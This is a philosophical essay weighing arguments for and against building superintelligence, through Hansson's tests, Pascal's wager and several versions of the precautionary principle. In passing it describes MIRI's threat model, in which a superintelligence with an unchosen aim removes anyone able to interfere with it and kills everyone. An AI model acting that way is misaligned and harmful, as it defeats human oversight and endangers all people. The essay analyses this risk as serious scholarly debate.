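The test of alternative effects involves looking for an opposite effect that the same act could have. Applied to the argument against building superintelligence, it produces this counterargument:

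1. Superintelligence could kill everyone.
2. Everyone's death ought not to happen.
3. So nobody ought to build superintelligence.
4. However, if somebody builds it, a cure for ageing is no less plausible than everyone's death.
5. Curing ageing is at least as urgent as preventing everyone's death.
6. So somebody ought to build superintelligence.

Line 4 is true if the cure is at least as plausible as the catastrophe, or if nobody can tell which is more plausible. Critics therefore don't have to give probabilities, but they can't ignore evidence that one effect is more likely. Without this condition, the smoker could reply that cigarettes might also protect people from disease, which is conceivable but much less plausible.

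Line 5 is about how much each effect matters. Without it, someone could answer "that faulty heater might burn the house down" with "it might also keep the cat warm". The heater may be more likely to warm the cat than to start a fire, but a fire matters much more, so the cat's warmth is a poor reason to leave the heater on.

Hansson qualifies line 6 in a note, saying that if the two effects are equally urgent, the counterargument removes the reason for not building superintelligence but doesn't establish that anyone should build it.

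Opponents of superintelligence can dispute line 4. If MIRI is right that nearly any aim would be dangerous and that developers can't reliably choose a system's aim, a cure for ageing is less plausible than a catastrophe, because only the cure requires an unusual kind of aim. Supporters can deny either part of that reasoning, but they can't defend line 4 by pointing out that a cure is possible, since line 4 compares the plausibility of two outcomes.

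Opponents can also dispute line 5, especially if they count future generations. Even a supporter who counts only people alive now would have to show that losing the chance of a longer life is as bad as losing the decades many people would otherwise have.

The test also applies to the positive argument, that somebody ought to build superintelligence because it could cure ageing. The opposite effect is then everyone's death, and the counterargument succeeds if that is no less plausible than a cure and at least as urgent to prevent. Putting the two applications together gives nine combinations:

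| | Preventing everyone's death is more urgent | They are equally urgent | Curing ageing is more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone's death is more plausible** | The argument for building fails | The argument for building fails | Neither argument fails |
| **Nobody can tell, or they are equally plausible** | The argument for building fails | Both arguments fail | The argument against building fails |
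| **A cure is more plausible** | Neither argument fails | The argument against building fails | The argument against building fails |

The middle cell is the only one in which both arguments fail. In two of the corners, the test defeats neither. For example, somebody may find it more plausible that superintelligence will go well, but regard extinction as far worse than ageing and so more urgent to prevent. They then have to decide how much extra plausibility makes up for how much extra harm, and they can't settle that by arguing from bare possibilities.

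Hansson doesn't expect his test to end every dispute. One of his examples is the fear that armies will use insect-sized flying robots to attack people. Somebody could reply that the same robots would make spying easier, and that countries that know more about each other are less likely to go to war. The critic might then point out that terrorists could use the robots too, and the defender might answer that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson takes the argument no further. He values the test because it makes people examine their assumptions.

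### The test of alternative causes

The other test is whether the same effect, or one that matters as much, could happen without the act. One of Hansson's examples is the worry that nanotechnology will widen the gap between people who have access to it and people who don't. Any useful new technology could do this, including whatever researchers would work on instead, so it isn't much of an objection to nanotechnology in particular.

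For superintelligence, the test produces a version of Bostrom's reply:

1. Superintelligence could kill everyone.
2. Everyone's death ought not to happen.
3. So nobody ought to build superintelligence.
4. However, everyone's death is no less plausible if nobody builds superintelligence than if somebody does.
5. So somebody ought to build superintelligence.

This version has no line about urgency, because the effect is the same in both cases. If the effects differed, the critic would have to add that preventing the effect that could happen without superintelligence is at least as urgent as preventing the other.

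Opponents of superintelligence can dispute line 4. An engineered plague or a nuclear war might kill everyone, but it is hard for either to reach every last person, whereas the superintelligence MIRI describes would have a reason to remove anyone able to interfere with it. Supporters can reply that other technologies are also becoming more dangerous. But a plague could still happen after somebody builds superintelligence, so building it makes people safer only if it reduces the other dangers by more than the danger it adds.

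Supporters might prefer to talk about ageing. This makes line 4 much easier to defend, but "everyone's death" then means separate deaths, so the argument needs the missing line about urgency, which opponents can reject. That line would say that preventing these deaths is at least as urgent as preventing the sudden end of humanity.

The positive argument has a similar weakness. Enthusiasts claimed that nanotechnology could cheaply remove salt from seawater. Hansson objects that nobody knew whether nanotechnology, biotechnology or something else was most likely to achieve this. Without a credible outline of a solution, the hope was a reason to support research in general. Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the hope of curing disease in much the same way, by pointing to gene therapy and narrow medical AI.

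A supporter can answer that a superintelligence would do medical research far better than people using narrow tools, so a cure in time for people now alive is less plausible without one. This reply is reasonable, but it is a claim about speed. It needs evidence about which missing discoveries are holding medicine back, and whether more intelligence would produce them or researchers would still have to wait years for trial results.

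### Pascal's wager and the many gods

Some people think that a large enough catastrophe makes these comparisons unnecessary, because even a tiny chance of it should outweigh everything else. In the best-known argument of this kind, the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God even if they think God probably doesn't exist. If God exists, believers gain eternal happiness, and if not, they lose only a few pleasures.

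Pascal's argument uses expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-million chance of winning £5 million has an expected value of £5. If the prize is infinite, any probability above zero gives an infinite expected value, so Pascal doesn't need to show that God is likely to exist.

One reply is the many-gods objection. There might be a different god who rewards people for following the evidence and severely punishes anyone who believes in order to avoid punishment. This god seems unlikely, but Pascal's argument works for any probability above zero. Believing could therefore bring infinite loss as well as infinite gain, so the wager no longer supports either choice.

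Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, repeats another difficulty, raised by the philosopher Alan Hájek. Someone who ignores Pascal and goes out for a hamburger still has some chance of ending up believing in God, and a small chance of an infinite reward is worth as much as a large chance. So going out for a hamburger also has infinite expected value.

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson used the many-gods objection against a rule he called the catastrophe principle. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, explain that under this rule, the mere possibility that an activity will cause a catastrophe is enough to require a remedy. Manson objected that the remedy might also cause a catastrophe. In an example that Rendall takes from him, cutting carbon emissions leads to a worldwide depression, which brings to power militarists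 who start a nuclear war.

A defender could limit the rule to remedies that can't themselves cause a catastrophe, but then it would never apply. *Final paper for PHIL321*, a student essay on Manson, points out that nobody can completely rule out that a remedy will cause one. A ban on superintelligence, for example, might lead to a war between a country that enforces it and one that breaks it.

### When one story has better evidence

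The many-gods objection depends on refusing to compare probabilities, which Rendall argues makes sense only if the losses are infinite. The death of everyone on Earth would be an enormous loss, but a finite one, so it matters how likely each option is to cause it. High emissions and emission cuts could both lead to disaster, but scientists understand how greenhouse gases warm the planet and have evidence that higher concentrations are more dangerous. Manson's story about militarists has no comparable support.

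In *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, Franklin makes a related complaint about philosophers who invent gods with strange motives. He writes that people who make real decisions, such as safety engineers at nuclear power plants, can't indulge in such inventions.

In the neuroethics paper, Hansson shows how evidence can rule out a mere possibility. In 1969 some people feared polywater, a supposed form of water that would convert all other water on Earth into itself and end life. Its alleged properties made little chemical sense, and scientists soon showed that it didn't exist. Others later feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a machine that smashes particles together, would destroy the Earth. But particles with at least as much energy constantly hit the Earth from space without destroying it.

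There is no similar natural experiment for superintelligence, because nobody has observed it being built on other planets. People have to rely on evidence about how it might cause harm or do good. MIRI's chain of reasons describes how a catastrophe would happen, and anyone can examine each step separately. The hope of a cure also rests on a chain of reasons, starting with the research a superintelligence could do. Both are much better supported than the idea of a god who punishes believers, so the many-gods objection is not enough to dismiss either.

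The reply raises the problem of how much better the evidence has to be. Rendall discusses the possibility that television signals might attract aliens, who could either save the Earth or destroy it. The two chances are very unlikely to be exactly equal. If a vague hunch were enough to decide the matter, people might have to stop broadcasting because the aliens seem slightly more likely to be hostile. Rendall doesn't dismiss this conclusion outright, but he thinks a rule against risking apocalypse should cover only a few truly apocalyptic dangers.

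Turner and Hartzell describe the opposite problem. If people need strong evidence of a threat before they take precautions, they can't take any while the science is uncertain, which is when the precautionary principle is supposed to help. A workable standard has to exclude the aliens without requiring proof. I don't expect the evidence on superintelligence to come close to proof before somebody builds one.

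### Whether the fear of AI is a Pascal's wager

Unlike the writers in the first section who reversed the argument against superintelligence, Leben claims in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* that the two sides cancel out. He begins with a Pascal-style case against AI: a plausible chance of infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit, the destruction of humanity would be an infinite loss, and AI has a plausible chance of causing it. He requires the chance to be plausible in order to exclude cases like the collider.

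Leben then adds the possibility that humanity will die out because it didn't build superintelligent AI. He finds this plausible too, though he admits this is only his personal estimate. He concludes that the two infinite losses cancel out, which leaves only the finite benefits. Since these could include an end to poverty, disease and war, he thinks people should build AI.

The cancelling step is a mistake. If each loss is infinite, building AI and leaving it unbuilt both have an expected value of minus infinity. Finite benefits such as the end of poverty can't break the tie, because minus infinity plus any finite number is still minus infinity.

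The argument works better if the losses are finite, but then the two dangers cancel out only if they are equally likely. Suppose the loss is eight billion lives, and the chance of losing them is 10% if people build AI and 9% if they don't. Building it would mean losing 80 million more lives on average, and the other benefits would have to make up for that. If the percentages were the other way round, the same calculation would favour building it. Showing that both dangers are plausible therefore doesn't show that they cancel out.

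Critics also use the name "Pascal's wager" to dismiss the fear of AI, meaning that it depends on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. This is unfair to people such as Soares and Hinton, who have given figures of 10% or more. People also routinely act on much smaller probabilities. In an example that Rendall adapts, one adviser puts the yearly risk of a fire at one in 10,000, and another puts it at one in 1,000. The homeowner thinks there is a 60% chance that the first is right and a 40% chance that the second is, which makes the overall risk 0.046%. If the insurance would be worth $500,000 after a fire, it is worth $230 a year, so the homeowner should pay $200 for it.

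The criticism is stronger against arguments that depend on the far future. One such argument is that trillions of trillions of people could live one day, so even a tiny chance of helping them matters more than anything else. The tiny probability here is the chance that so many people will ever exist, and it becomes even smaller if AI is likely to kill everyone soon. An argument for building superintelligence has the same weakness if it multiplies a tiny chance of living for millions of years by the length of such a life.

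Other writers welcome the comparison with Pascal. In *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk*, Haller uses reasoning like Pascal's to defend precautions when uncertain scientific models predict a catastrophe. He argues that even people who aren't convinced by the models have a self-interested reason to be careful.

Adding a percentage does not by itself make an argument better than one from mere possibility. The claim that smoking kills about half of smokers is based on what has happened to smokers, whereas a figure of 10% for superintelligence is a judgement about something that doesn't exist. Even careful engineering estimates of risk can be far too low. Hansson (2016), in *Evaluating the Uncertainties*, cites a 1975 report that predicted one damaged nuclear reactor core per 20,000 years of reactor operation. After about 15,000 years of operation, ten cores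 had been damaged, or one per 1,500 years, roughly thirteen times the predicted rate.

### Five steps and three signs of seriousness

In 2011 Hansson included his two tests in a longer procedure for judging new technologies:

1. Look for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Use science to make some of them more specific and to refute others.
3. Apply the tests of alternative effects and alternative causes.
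4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are.
5. Look for a course of action that people could defend afterwards, however things turn out.

For superintelligence, the search in step 1 should cover more than human extinction and a cure for ageing. For instance, a ban might lead to a war, or narrow AI might prevent the next plague without superintelligence.

Genetic engineering shows how step 2 can work. In July 1974 scientists voluntarily put off some experiments that combined DNA from different sources, because they feared the results might be dangerous. In February 1975, after intensive study, participants at a conference agreed that the dangers were manageable, and scientists resumed the experiments with safeguards. Hansson says that massive evidence has since confirmed their decision, although some activists still describe the technology as largely unknown. Researchers can study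 parts of the AI question in a similar way. For example, they can test whether a training method reliably gives a system the intended aim. But a good result with today's systems might not apply to one much more capable than people.

In step 4, Hansson uses three signs that a possibility is serious: it is new, it has no limits in space or time, and it interferes with a complex system in balance. Superintelligence is new, since people have never lived alongside anything more intelligent than themselves. The catastrophe that MIRI predicts has no limits in space or time, because it would reach everyone and never end. Superintelligence could also interfere with complex systems in balance by disturbing economies, governments and the natural world all at once.

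Death from ageing is a terrible harm, but it has few of these signs. It is as old as humanity, and societies have adapted to it. An engineered plague has more of them, since it would be new and could spread everywhere, so the criteria also support taking some of the dangers in Bostrom's reply seriously. They even apply to a cure for ageing, which would be new and possibly permanent, and would disrupt pensions, families and politics.

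Hansson uses these criteria to decide which possibilities deserve attention, and novelty is relevant to that because past experience is a poor guide to new things. A supporter of superintelligence may object that the criteria favour the status quo, since every invention is new. That objection is fair against someone who uses novelty as a reason to ban things, but Hansson doesn't use it that way.

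Step 5 uses a method from *Hypothetical Retrospection* (Hansson, 2007). People imagine that one possible future has happened and judge their decision from that point, using the values they have now. Because they do this in advance, they can include a future in which nobody survives to look back.

Suppose people build superintelligence because it "could" cure ageing, and it kills everyone. Their decision would be very hard to defend if they had known of reasons to expect this and had answered them only by raising another possibility. Now suppose they don't build it, and a woman is dying of a disease it might have cured. They would have a better answer for her if they had looked for safer ways to build it and other ways to treat her disease than if they could say only that it might have been dangerous.

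## Precautionary rules that forbid every option

Hansson's tests apply to one argument at a time, but governments often want a general rule for dangers that scientists don't yet understand. The precautionary principle is a family of such rules, which tell people to guard against serious harm before scientists are certain about it. Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, traces it to Sweden and West Germany in the late 1960s. It began in environmental law and later spread to medicine and new technologies. People kept rewording it, and Ahteensuu (2007), in *Defending the Precautionary Principle Against Three Criticisms*, mentions a survey by the philosopher Per Sandin that lists nineteen versions.

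Clarke compares three well-known ones:

| Version | The rule in brief | Applied to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | If serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective protection. | Governments may not reject a safety law merely because nobody has proved the danger. |
| Seas at Risk conference, 1994 | If the worst case is serious enough, a small doubt about safety is enough to stop an activity. | Nobody may build it while any doubt remains. |
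| Wingspread Statement, 1998 | People should take precautions before they fully understand cause and effect, and those who propose an activity bear the burden of proof. | Developers must make the case for its safety before they build it. |

The Rio version is weak. It forbids using doubt as an excuse for delay, but it is compatible with cost-benefit analysis, in which governments compare the likely costs and benefits of each option. The Seas at Risk version is strong, because if an activity could have a terrible outcome, even a small doubt about its safety is enough to forbid it, whatever its benefits or the dangers of the alternatives. The strength of the Wingspread version depends on how much proof developers have to provide.

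### Why the strong rule leaves nothing to choose

The strong version amounts to "reject any option that might cause a catastrophe". For superintelligence, this leads to the following argument:

1. People ought to reject any option that might cause a catastrophe.
2. Building superintelligence might cause a catastrophe.
3. Leaving it unbuilt might cause a catastrophe.
4. So people ought to reject building it, and they also ought to reject leaving it unbuilt.

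Nobody can obey both instructions. A compromise doesn't help, because a ten-year pause might let a careless country take the lead, and a slow, closely supervised project might still lose control of its system. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the strong rule, writes in *Precautions & nature* that the rule threatens to paralyse people by "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between".

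Line 3 is easy to defend because the rule requires so little evidence. Its defender only has to show that a plague or a war might happen without superintelligence, not that one is likely. An opponent of superintelligence who lowers the standard of proof to defend line 2 also makes line 3 easier to defend.

A precaution can do harm directly or by depriving people of something they need. Clarke cites examples of both from Sunstein. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident, authorities moved 270,000 people away from the radiation, and the move itself caused psychological harm. Strict testing of a new drug leads to deaths if the drug turns out to work, because patients go without it in the meantime. Limiting the rule to harm that people cause would resolve the drug case, but not Chernobyl or a war over a ban on superintelligence, because moving people and enforcing a ban are both acts.

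Ahteensuu points out that the usual wordings of the precautionary principle don't contradict themselves. The principle forbids every option when people also apply it to its own precautions and find each option dangerous enough to reject. Someone who leaves an unfamiliar mushroom in the wood can eat a sandwich instead, so the strong rule gives them a clear answer. Whether the rule paralyses people deciding about superintelligence depends on whether they have a similarly safe alternative.

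Clarke suggests that people overlook the problem because they apply the principle to one proposal at a time and judge a danger by how easily they can think of examples. He discusses Sandin's example of a hiker who doesn't drink from a mountain stream because there might be a dead reindeer upstream. Clarke thinks the hiker, who seems to consider only the danger of drinking, may also be keeping track of the danger of thirst without noticing. If so, common sense is closer to cost-benefit analysis than to the strong rule.

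### A paradox about longer lives

In *Extending Human Lifespan and the Precautionary Paradox*, Harris and Holm (2002) raised a similar objection about ageing. Walter Glannon had urged people to pause before developing life-extending treatments on a large scale, because the treatments might lead to shorter, more diseased lives. He pointed out that a gene can cause one disease and protect against another. For example, one copy of the sickle cell gene gives some protection from malaria, but two copies cause sickle cell disease.

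Harris and Holm reply that thousands of people will die of sickle cell disease during the pause. Caution therefore causes harm, which should make people hesitate to be cautious. They call this the "paradox of precaution".

They add that a strict rule would prevent people from finding out whether a danger is real. Before anyone had grown genetically modified plants, fears about them were only theoretical. A rule against any possible harm would have forbidden commercial crops, then the field trials that could have shown whether the crops were safe, and then the laboratory plants needed for the trials. A rule this strict would also forbid experiments that test whether a training method reliably gives an AI system the intended aim.

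Harris and Holm's version of the principle is much stronger than the Rio version, though they describe it as fairly weak. It requires measures that "effectively prevent the possibility of harm", even if the harm is unlikely, and it doesn't require the measures to be cost-effective. Their paradox is therefore a good objection to an automatic ban, but not to a government acting before it has proof.

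Sickle cell disease and ageing will certainly kill people during a pause, but those deaths count against pausing only if superintelligence would have produced a treatment that worked in time.

### Peterson's proof

In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), the philosopher Martin Peterson argues that no version of the principle can be a reasonable rule for decisions that may end fatally, because it conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. He does not object that the principle forbids everything.

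Peterson begins with a strict precautionary rule, under which people should prefer the option less likely to end fatally and regard two options as equally good if they are equally likely to do so. Suppose two designs for a superintelligence are equally likely to kill everyone. If everyone survives, one will probably cure ageing and the other will probably cure only baldness. Under the strict rule, the designs are equally good. But Peterson also requires that, all else being equal, an option is better if it makes a worse outcome less likely. Curing only baldness is worse than curing ageing, so this requirement favours the design that will probably cure ageing and conflicts with the strict rule.

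A defender could answer by letting the benefits decide between equally dangerous options. Peterson's second proof therefore uses a weaker version of the principle, which is the first of these four conditions:

1. If one option is sufficiently more likely than another to end fatally, people should prefer the other, provided that the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
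2. If a good outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for the loss.
3. If one option turns out at least as well as another in every possible state of the world, people should not prefer the other.
4. People can rank all the options consistently, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

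Peterson calls the second condition Archimedean. It means that people may trade some safety for benefits. To see how it clashes with the first condition, consider two plans for building superintelligence:

| | Everyone dies | Medicine improves slightly | Ageing is cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast plan | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Slow plan | 8% | 52% | 40% |

The slow plan is less likely than the fast plan to cure ageing, but also less likely to kill everyone. According to the Archimedean condition, some reduction in the chance of everyone's death exactly makes up for the smaller chance of a cure. If that reduction is two percentage points, the plans are equally good when their chances of killing everyone differ by two points. But if this difference makes the fast plan "sufficiently" more likely to end fatally, the first condition makes the slow plan better, which contradicts the plans being equally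 good.

The percentages are an illustration, since Peterson's proof needs only comparisons such as "more likely". If two points seem too few to matter, the example can use a larger loss of benefits and a larger reduction in risk. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that the third and fourth conditions aren't needed for a contradiction. The conflict is between putting safety from catastrophe first and trading some of that safety for other things.

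The rule in Peterson's second proof compares the two options and favours one if the other is sufficiently more likely to kill everyone, so it would not paralyse anyone choosing whether to build superintelligence. People can therefore avoid Sunstein's objection by comparing dangers, but they then have to answer Peterson's objection.

### Boyer-Kassem's reply

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepts Peterson's logic but disputes his premises, especially the Archimedean condition. Supporters of the precautionary principle think some outcomes are so bad that even enormous benefits can't justify risking them. The Archimedean condition assumes the opposite, so anyone who accepts the principle should reject the condition. Boyer-Kassem adds that the condition isn't part of standard decision theory and that Peterson introduced it for this proof.

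He also objects that Peterson's rule depends only on the most likely fatal outcome of each option. In his example, a nuclear power plant is leaking, and a team can repair it in either of two ways. Suppose the first method could kill the team in only one way, with a probability of 10%. The second could kill them in five separate ways, each with a probability of 4%, or 20% in total. Under Peterson's rule, the team would compare 10% with 4% and choose the second method, even though it is twice as likely to kill them.

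The same mistake could distort a comparison between building superintelligence and not building it. The danger of not building it is spread over engineered plagues, nuclear war and other threats. Each may be smaller than the danger from superintelligence, but a fair comparison has to use their total.

Boyer-Kassem also objects that Peterson assumes people can list the possible outcomes. Many supporters of the precautionary principle think it matters most when people can't. For example, the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer came as a surprise.

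Stewart replies by weakening Peterson's conditions. He limits the precautionary rule to options with exactly one catastrophic outcome each, which excludes the repair example. He also weakens the Archimedean condition so that it requires only one pair of options in which the more dangerous option is still acceptable. The contradiction remains, and defenders of the principle can escape it only by claiming that no such pair exists. That would mean no benefit could ever justify an option that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe.

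Some people may believe this about human extinction, but the view is demanding. If ending all international travel would reduce the chance of a plague that killed everyone by enough, they would have to support ending it, no matter how much people would lose. Someone who finds this too strict already accepts some trade between safety and benefits. They can still oppose superintelligence, but they need to explain why its benefits don't justify the danger. Boyer-Kassem thinks a coherent version of the precautionary principle probably exists, though he doesn't offer one.

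Stewart suggests using the two kinds of reasoning in sequence. People would first keep only the options that are best on at least one reasonable estimate of the probabilities and values, then use caution to choose among them. If reasonable estimates of the danger from superintelligence range from 1% to 90%, both building it and not building it may survive the first step. The result then depends on which cautious rule people use in the second.

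### Choosing the best worst case

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If people always followed it, they wouldn't cross a road to buy bread. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed using it as a precautionary principle only under certain conditions, most of which he took from the political philosopher John Rawls. The rule applies when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and can't accept some possible outcomes of the other options. Gardiner added that only realistic outcomes should count.

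The condition about probabilities seems to fit superintelligence, since experts' estimates differ widely. The condition about gains is more doubtful. A healthy woman of twenty who expects sixty more good years may care little about living for centuries, but a woman her age with a fatal illness may care about a cure more than anything else. Clarke concludes that Gardiner's version avoids the paradox but applies to far fewer cases than people usually want the principle to cover.

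Even if all the conditions hold, maximin supports caution only if the worst realistic outcome without superintelligence is better than extinction. It is better if the worst that could realistically happen is that people go on ageing and dying while children are born. But if a plague could realistically end humanity, the worst outcomes of the two options are equally bad, and maximin supports neither. This is true even if extinction is a hundred times more likely with superintelligence than without it, because maximin does not weigh outcomes by their probability.

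### Testing the precaution by its own standard

Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) offers a fix that can work even when the baseline risk is grave. Steel argues that a precaution should be proportional to the threat, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also forbid it under the same standard of evidence. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

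Boyer-Kassem quotes a version of the principle from Steel's book that we can test in this way. Under this version, people should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which it can lead to a catastrophe. MIRI describes such a mechanism for superintelligence, although critics dispute some steps in its reasoning.

Suppose a government proposes to enforce a ban by bombing data centres in countries that have nuclear weapons. This could also plausibly lead to a catastrophe, since those countries might retaliate. The rule that recommends restricting superintelligence would therefore forbid enforcing the restriction this way. A ban that countries agree to and verify through inspections is more likely to satisfy the rule. If someone's standard of evidence is so low that even inspections count as a plausible path to nuclear war, they can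 raise it, but they must then apply the higher standard to superintelligence too.

An engineered plague is different because it would come from biological research, not from the ban on superintelligence, and the same precautionary rule would restrict that research. Supporters of superintelligence may reply that such restrictions will fail and that only a superintelligence could protect people, but that superintelligence would still have to remove more danger than it added.

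Steel's approach can therefore favour caution even when leaving superintelligence unbuilt is very dangerous, provided that people can deal with those dangers in other ways. Slowing medical progress would leave some lives unsaved, so efficiency favours limits on the most dangerous systems over a ban that also stops narrow medical AI. It also favours a temporary halt over a permanent one if both would work equally well.

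### Who has to prove what

A burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove its case, so the jury should acquit if it has a reasonable doubt. Under the Wingspread Statement, the developers of superintelligence would bear the burden of proof.

Clarke points out that what developers must prove can vary from mild to impossible. They might have to show only that the expected benefits exceed the expected costs, or they might have to show that there is no risk of serious harm at all. Harris and Holm argue that nobody could meet the stricter standard, because proving that a technology will never cause serious harm would require checking every future use of it, just as proving that all ravens are black would require checking every raven.

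If leaving superintelligence unbuilt is also dangerous, a more reasonable standard is that developers should show that building it would leave people better off. This still favours caution for now if MIRI is right that developers have no reliable way to give a system a particular aim. But the standard would be easier to meet if the danger of not building superintelligence were greater, and better evidence that developers can control it could eventually be enough.

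This rule avoids paralysis by putting the burden of proof on only one side. A supporter of superintelligence can object that a ban is also a proposal, and that its advocates should have to show it will prevent more deaths than it causes. If both sides had to prove their case before anything could happen, the paralysis would return. Opponents of superintelligence therefore need a reason to put the burden on developers, and one possible reason is that developers would be exposing everyone else to the danger.

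### The principle in recent writing on AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They base this duty on the precautionary principle and on the right to life in human rights law. They accept that there is no scientific consensus on the size of the risk, but say people generally agree it isn't zero.

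"Not zero" is a very low threshold, and the risk of a war over AI restrictions would also meet it. But Druzin and colleagues argue for a duty to regulate, not an automatic ban. They say scientific uncertainty can't justify doing nothing, which is close to the Rio version. Such a duty doesn't paralyse states, because they can choose regulations that don't create a greater danger. However, the duty alone doesn't determine how strict the regulations should be, or whether states should prevent superintelligence altogether.

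Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, puts the burden on developers of artificial general intelligence (by which he means AI with flexible abilities like those of humans) to show that its risks are manageable. He states that this principle is not an absolute prohibition, so he avoids the strong rule that Sunstein criticises.

Klotz urges caution because general intelligence may be bad for a species' survival. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, whereas humans have already invented weapons that could wipe out humanity. The comparison is uneven because horseshoe crabs are a group of species and *Homo sapiens* is only one.

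He comes closest to the paralysis objection when he considers whether intelligence could prevent extinction, for example by deflecting asteroids or curing diseases. He calls this the most compelling objection to his view. He replies that no species has yet shown it can prevent its own extinction, and that intelligence also creates new dangers, seemingly faster than it learns to control them.

This reply only partly succeeds. If general intelligence endangers any species that has it, as Klotz argues, humanity is already in danger without AI. Supporters of superintelligence could use that as a reason to seek help from something more intelligent. Klotz would answer that AI would probably add to the danger, but to show this he has to compare the risk with AI to the risk without it, and the long history of horseshoe crabs helps little with that comparison.

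### When safety work may increase the harm

Some philosophers have used a similar argument against precaution. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that efforts to make AI safer may increase the eventual harm. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. If somebody gives it to her, she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

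Their argument about AI has the same structure:

1. AI will certainly have a serious safety failure at some point.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if people adopt safety measures than if they don't.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.
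5. So people shouldn't adopt the safety measures.

They suggest counting an event as a failure if it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. They don't object to all safety measures. Sterilising a scalpel, for instance, doesn't help it become more dangerous.

An optimist may deny line 1 and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety depends on people and equipment that sometimes fail. Safety also becomes harder to improve as it approaches perfection, just as a smaller bullseye is harder to hit, whereas causing damage doesn't require such precision. AI might help with safety too, but if its power to do harm got ahead of safety even briefly, the result could be disastrous.

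Others may deny line 2 because people could limit the damage, as cushions under the climber would. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same fallible people would have to limit it, and that nobody can bring back the dead. They concede that some measures could both prevent failures and limit the damage. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher, but she could also grab them as she fell, so they might be worth having.

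A third group objects to judging safety measures by the first failure alone. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this objection with a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. They agree that if we can save only the village, we should, even though the first attack will then be on the town. But they reply that future AI disasters are less certain than these attacks, and that a small early disaster might lead people to prevent a larger one.

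Some in this group argue that the benefits of AI could outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues reply in part that an AI able to cure cancer could also create a horrific virus. This reply is weak because it shows only that such a harm is possible.

The argument depends heavily on failure being certain. Suppose the climber is certain to fall without chalk, and a fall does one unit of harm without chalk and ten with it. If she is also certain to fall with chalk, using it raises the expected harm from one to ten. If chalk reduces her chance of falling to 50%, the expected harm is five, so she is still better off without it. But if chalk reduces the chance to 5%, the expected harm is half a unit, and she is better off with it. Similarly, safety work is worthwhile if it makes failure sufficiently less likely, even if any remaining failure is worse.

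The argument also becomes weaker if there is a limit to how much damage a failure can do. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that their reasoning applies only up to that limit. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence would kill everyone with or without better safety measures, delaying that failure would at least give people more years of life.

Even if the argument succeeds, it only counts against building superintelligence carefully and leaves open the option of not building it. A climber who learns that she is certain to fall if she climbs higher can come down while she is still four feet from the ground. Cappelen and colleagues list a ban on certain kinds of AI research among the policies that might follow from their argument.

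## When opposing reasons under uncertainty balance

Suppose a rising tide has trapped a family on a sandbank, and they could all drown whether they take a boat or swim. The boat sinks once in 10,000 crossings, drowning everyone aboard, while one in 100 families who try to swim drowns. Swimming is a hundred times more dangerous, so the two risks don't cancel out, and the family should take the boat.

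The expected loss is 0.0004 lives by boat and 0.04 by swimming. Two opposed risks cancel only if the products of probability and loss are equal:

*probability of disaster if people act × loss = probability of disaster if they don't act × loss*

Reasons can balance even when their probabilities differ. A ferry that carries 400 people and sinks once in 10,000 crossings also causes an average of 0.04 deaths per crossing. This equals the danger of the family's swim because the ferry carries a hundred times as many people, but the probability is a hundred times smaller.

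The slogans about superintelligence contain neither probabilities nor a common measure of loss, so their matching wording doesn't show that the risks are equal. Some dangers don't affect the comparison. For example, if an asteroid were going to hit the Earth and even a superintelligence couldn't deflect it, it would make both options worse by the same amount.

### Why "we can't know" does not mean fifty-fifty

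People who say the two sides cancel often reason that nobody knows what would happen with superintelligence or without it, so one disaster is as likely as the other. They rarely claim to have worked out the products. Their reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which is that people should treat possibilities as equally likely if they have no more reason to believe one than another. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, gives the example of a coin you know nothing about except that somebody is about to toss it. Any probability of heads other than a half would seem arbitrary.

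The principle gives conflicting probabilities when the possibilities can be divided in more than one way. In another of Greaves's examples, somebody is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that each cover has a single colour. The principle gives red a probability of a half if you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but much less if you list red, blue, yellow and so on, even though you have learned nothing new about the books.

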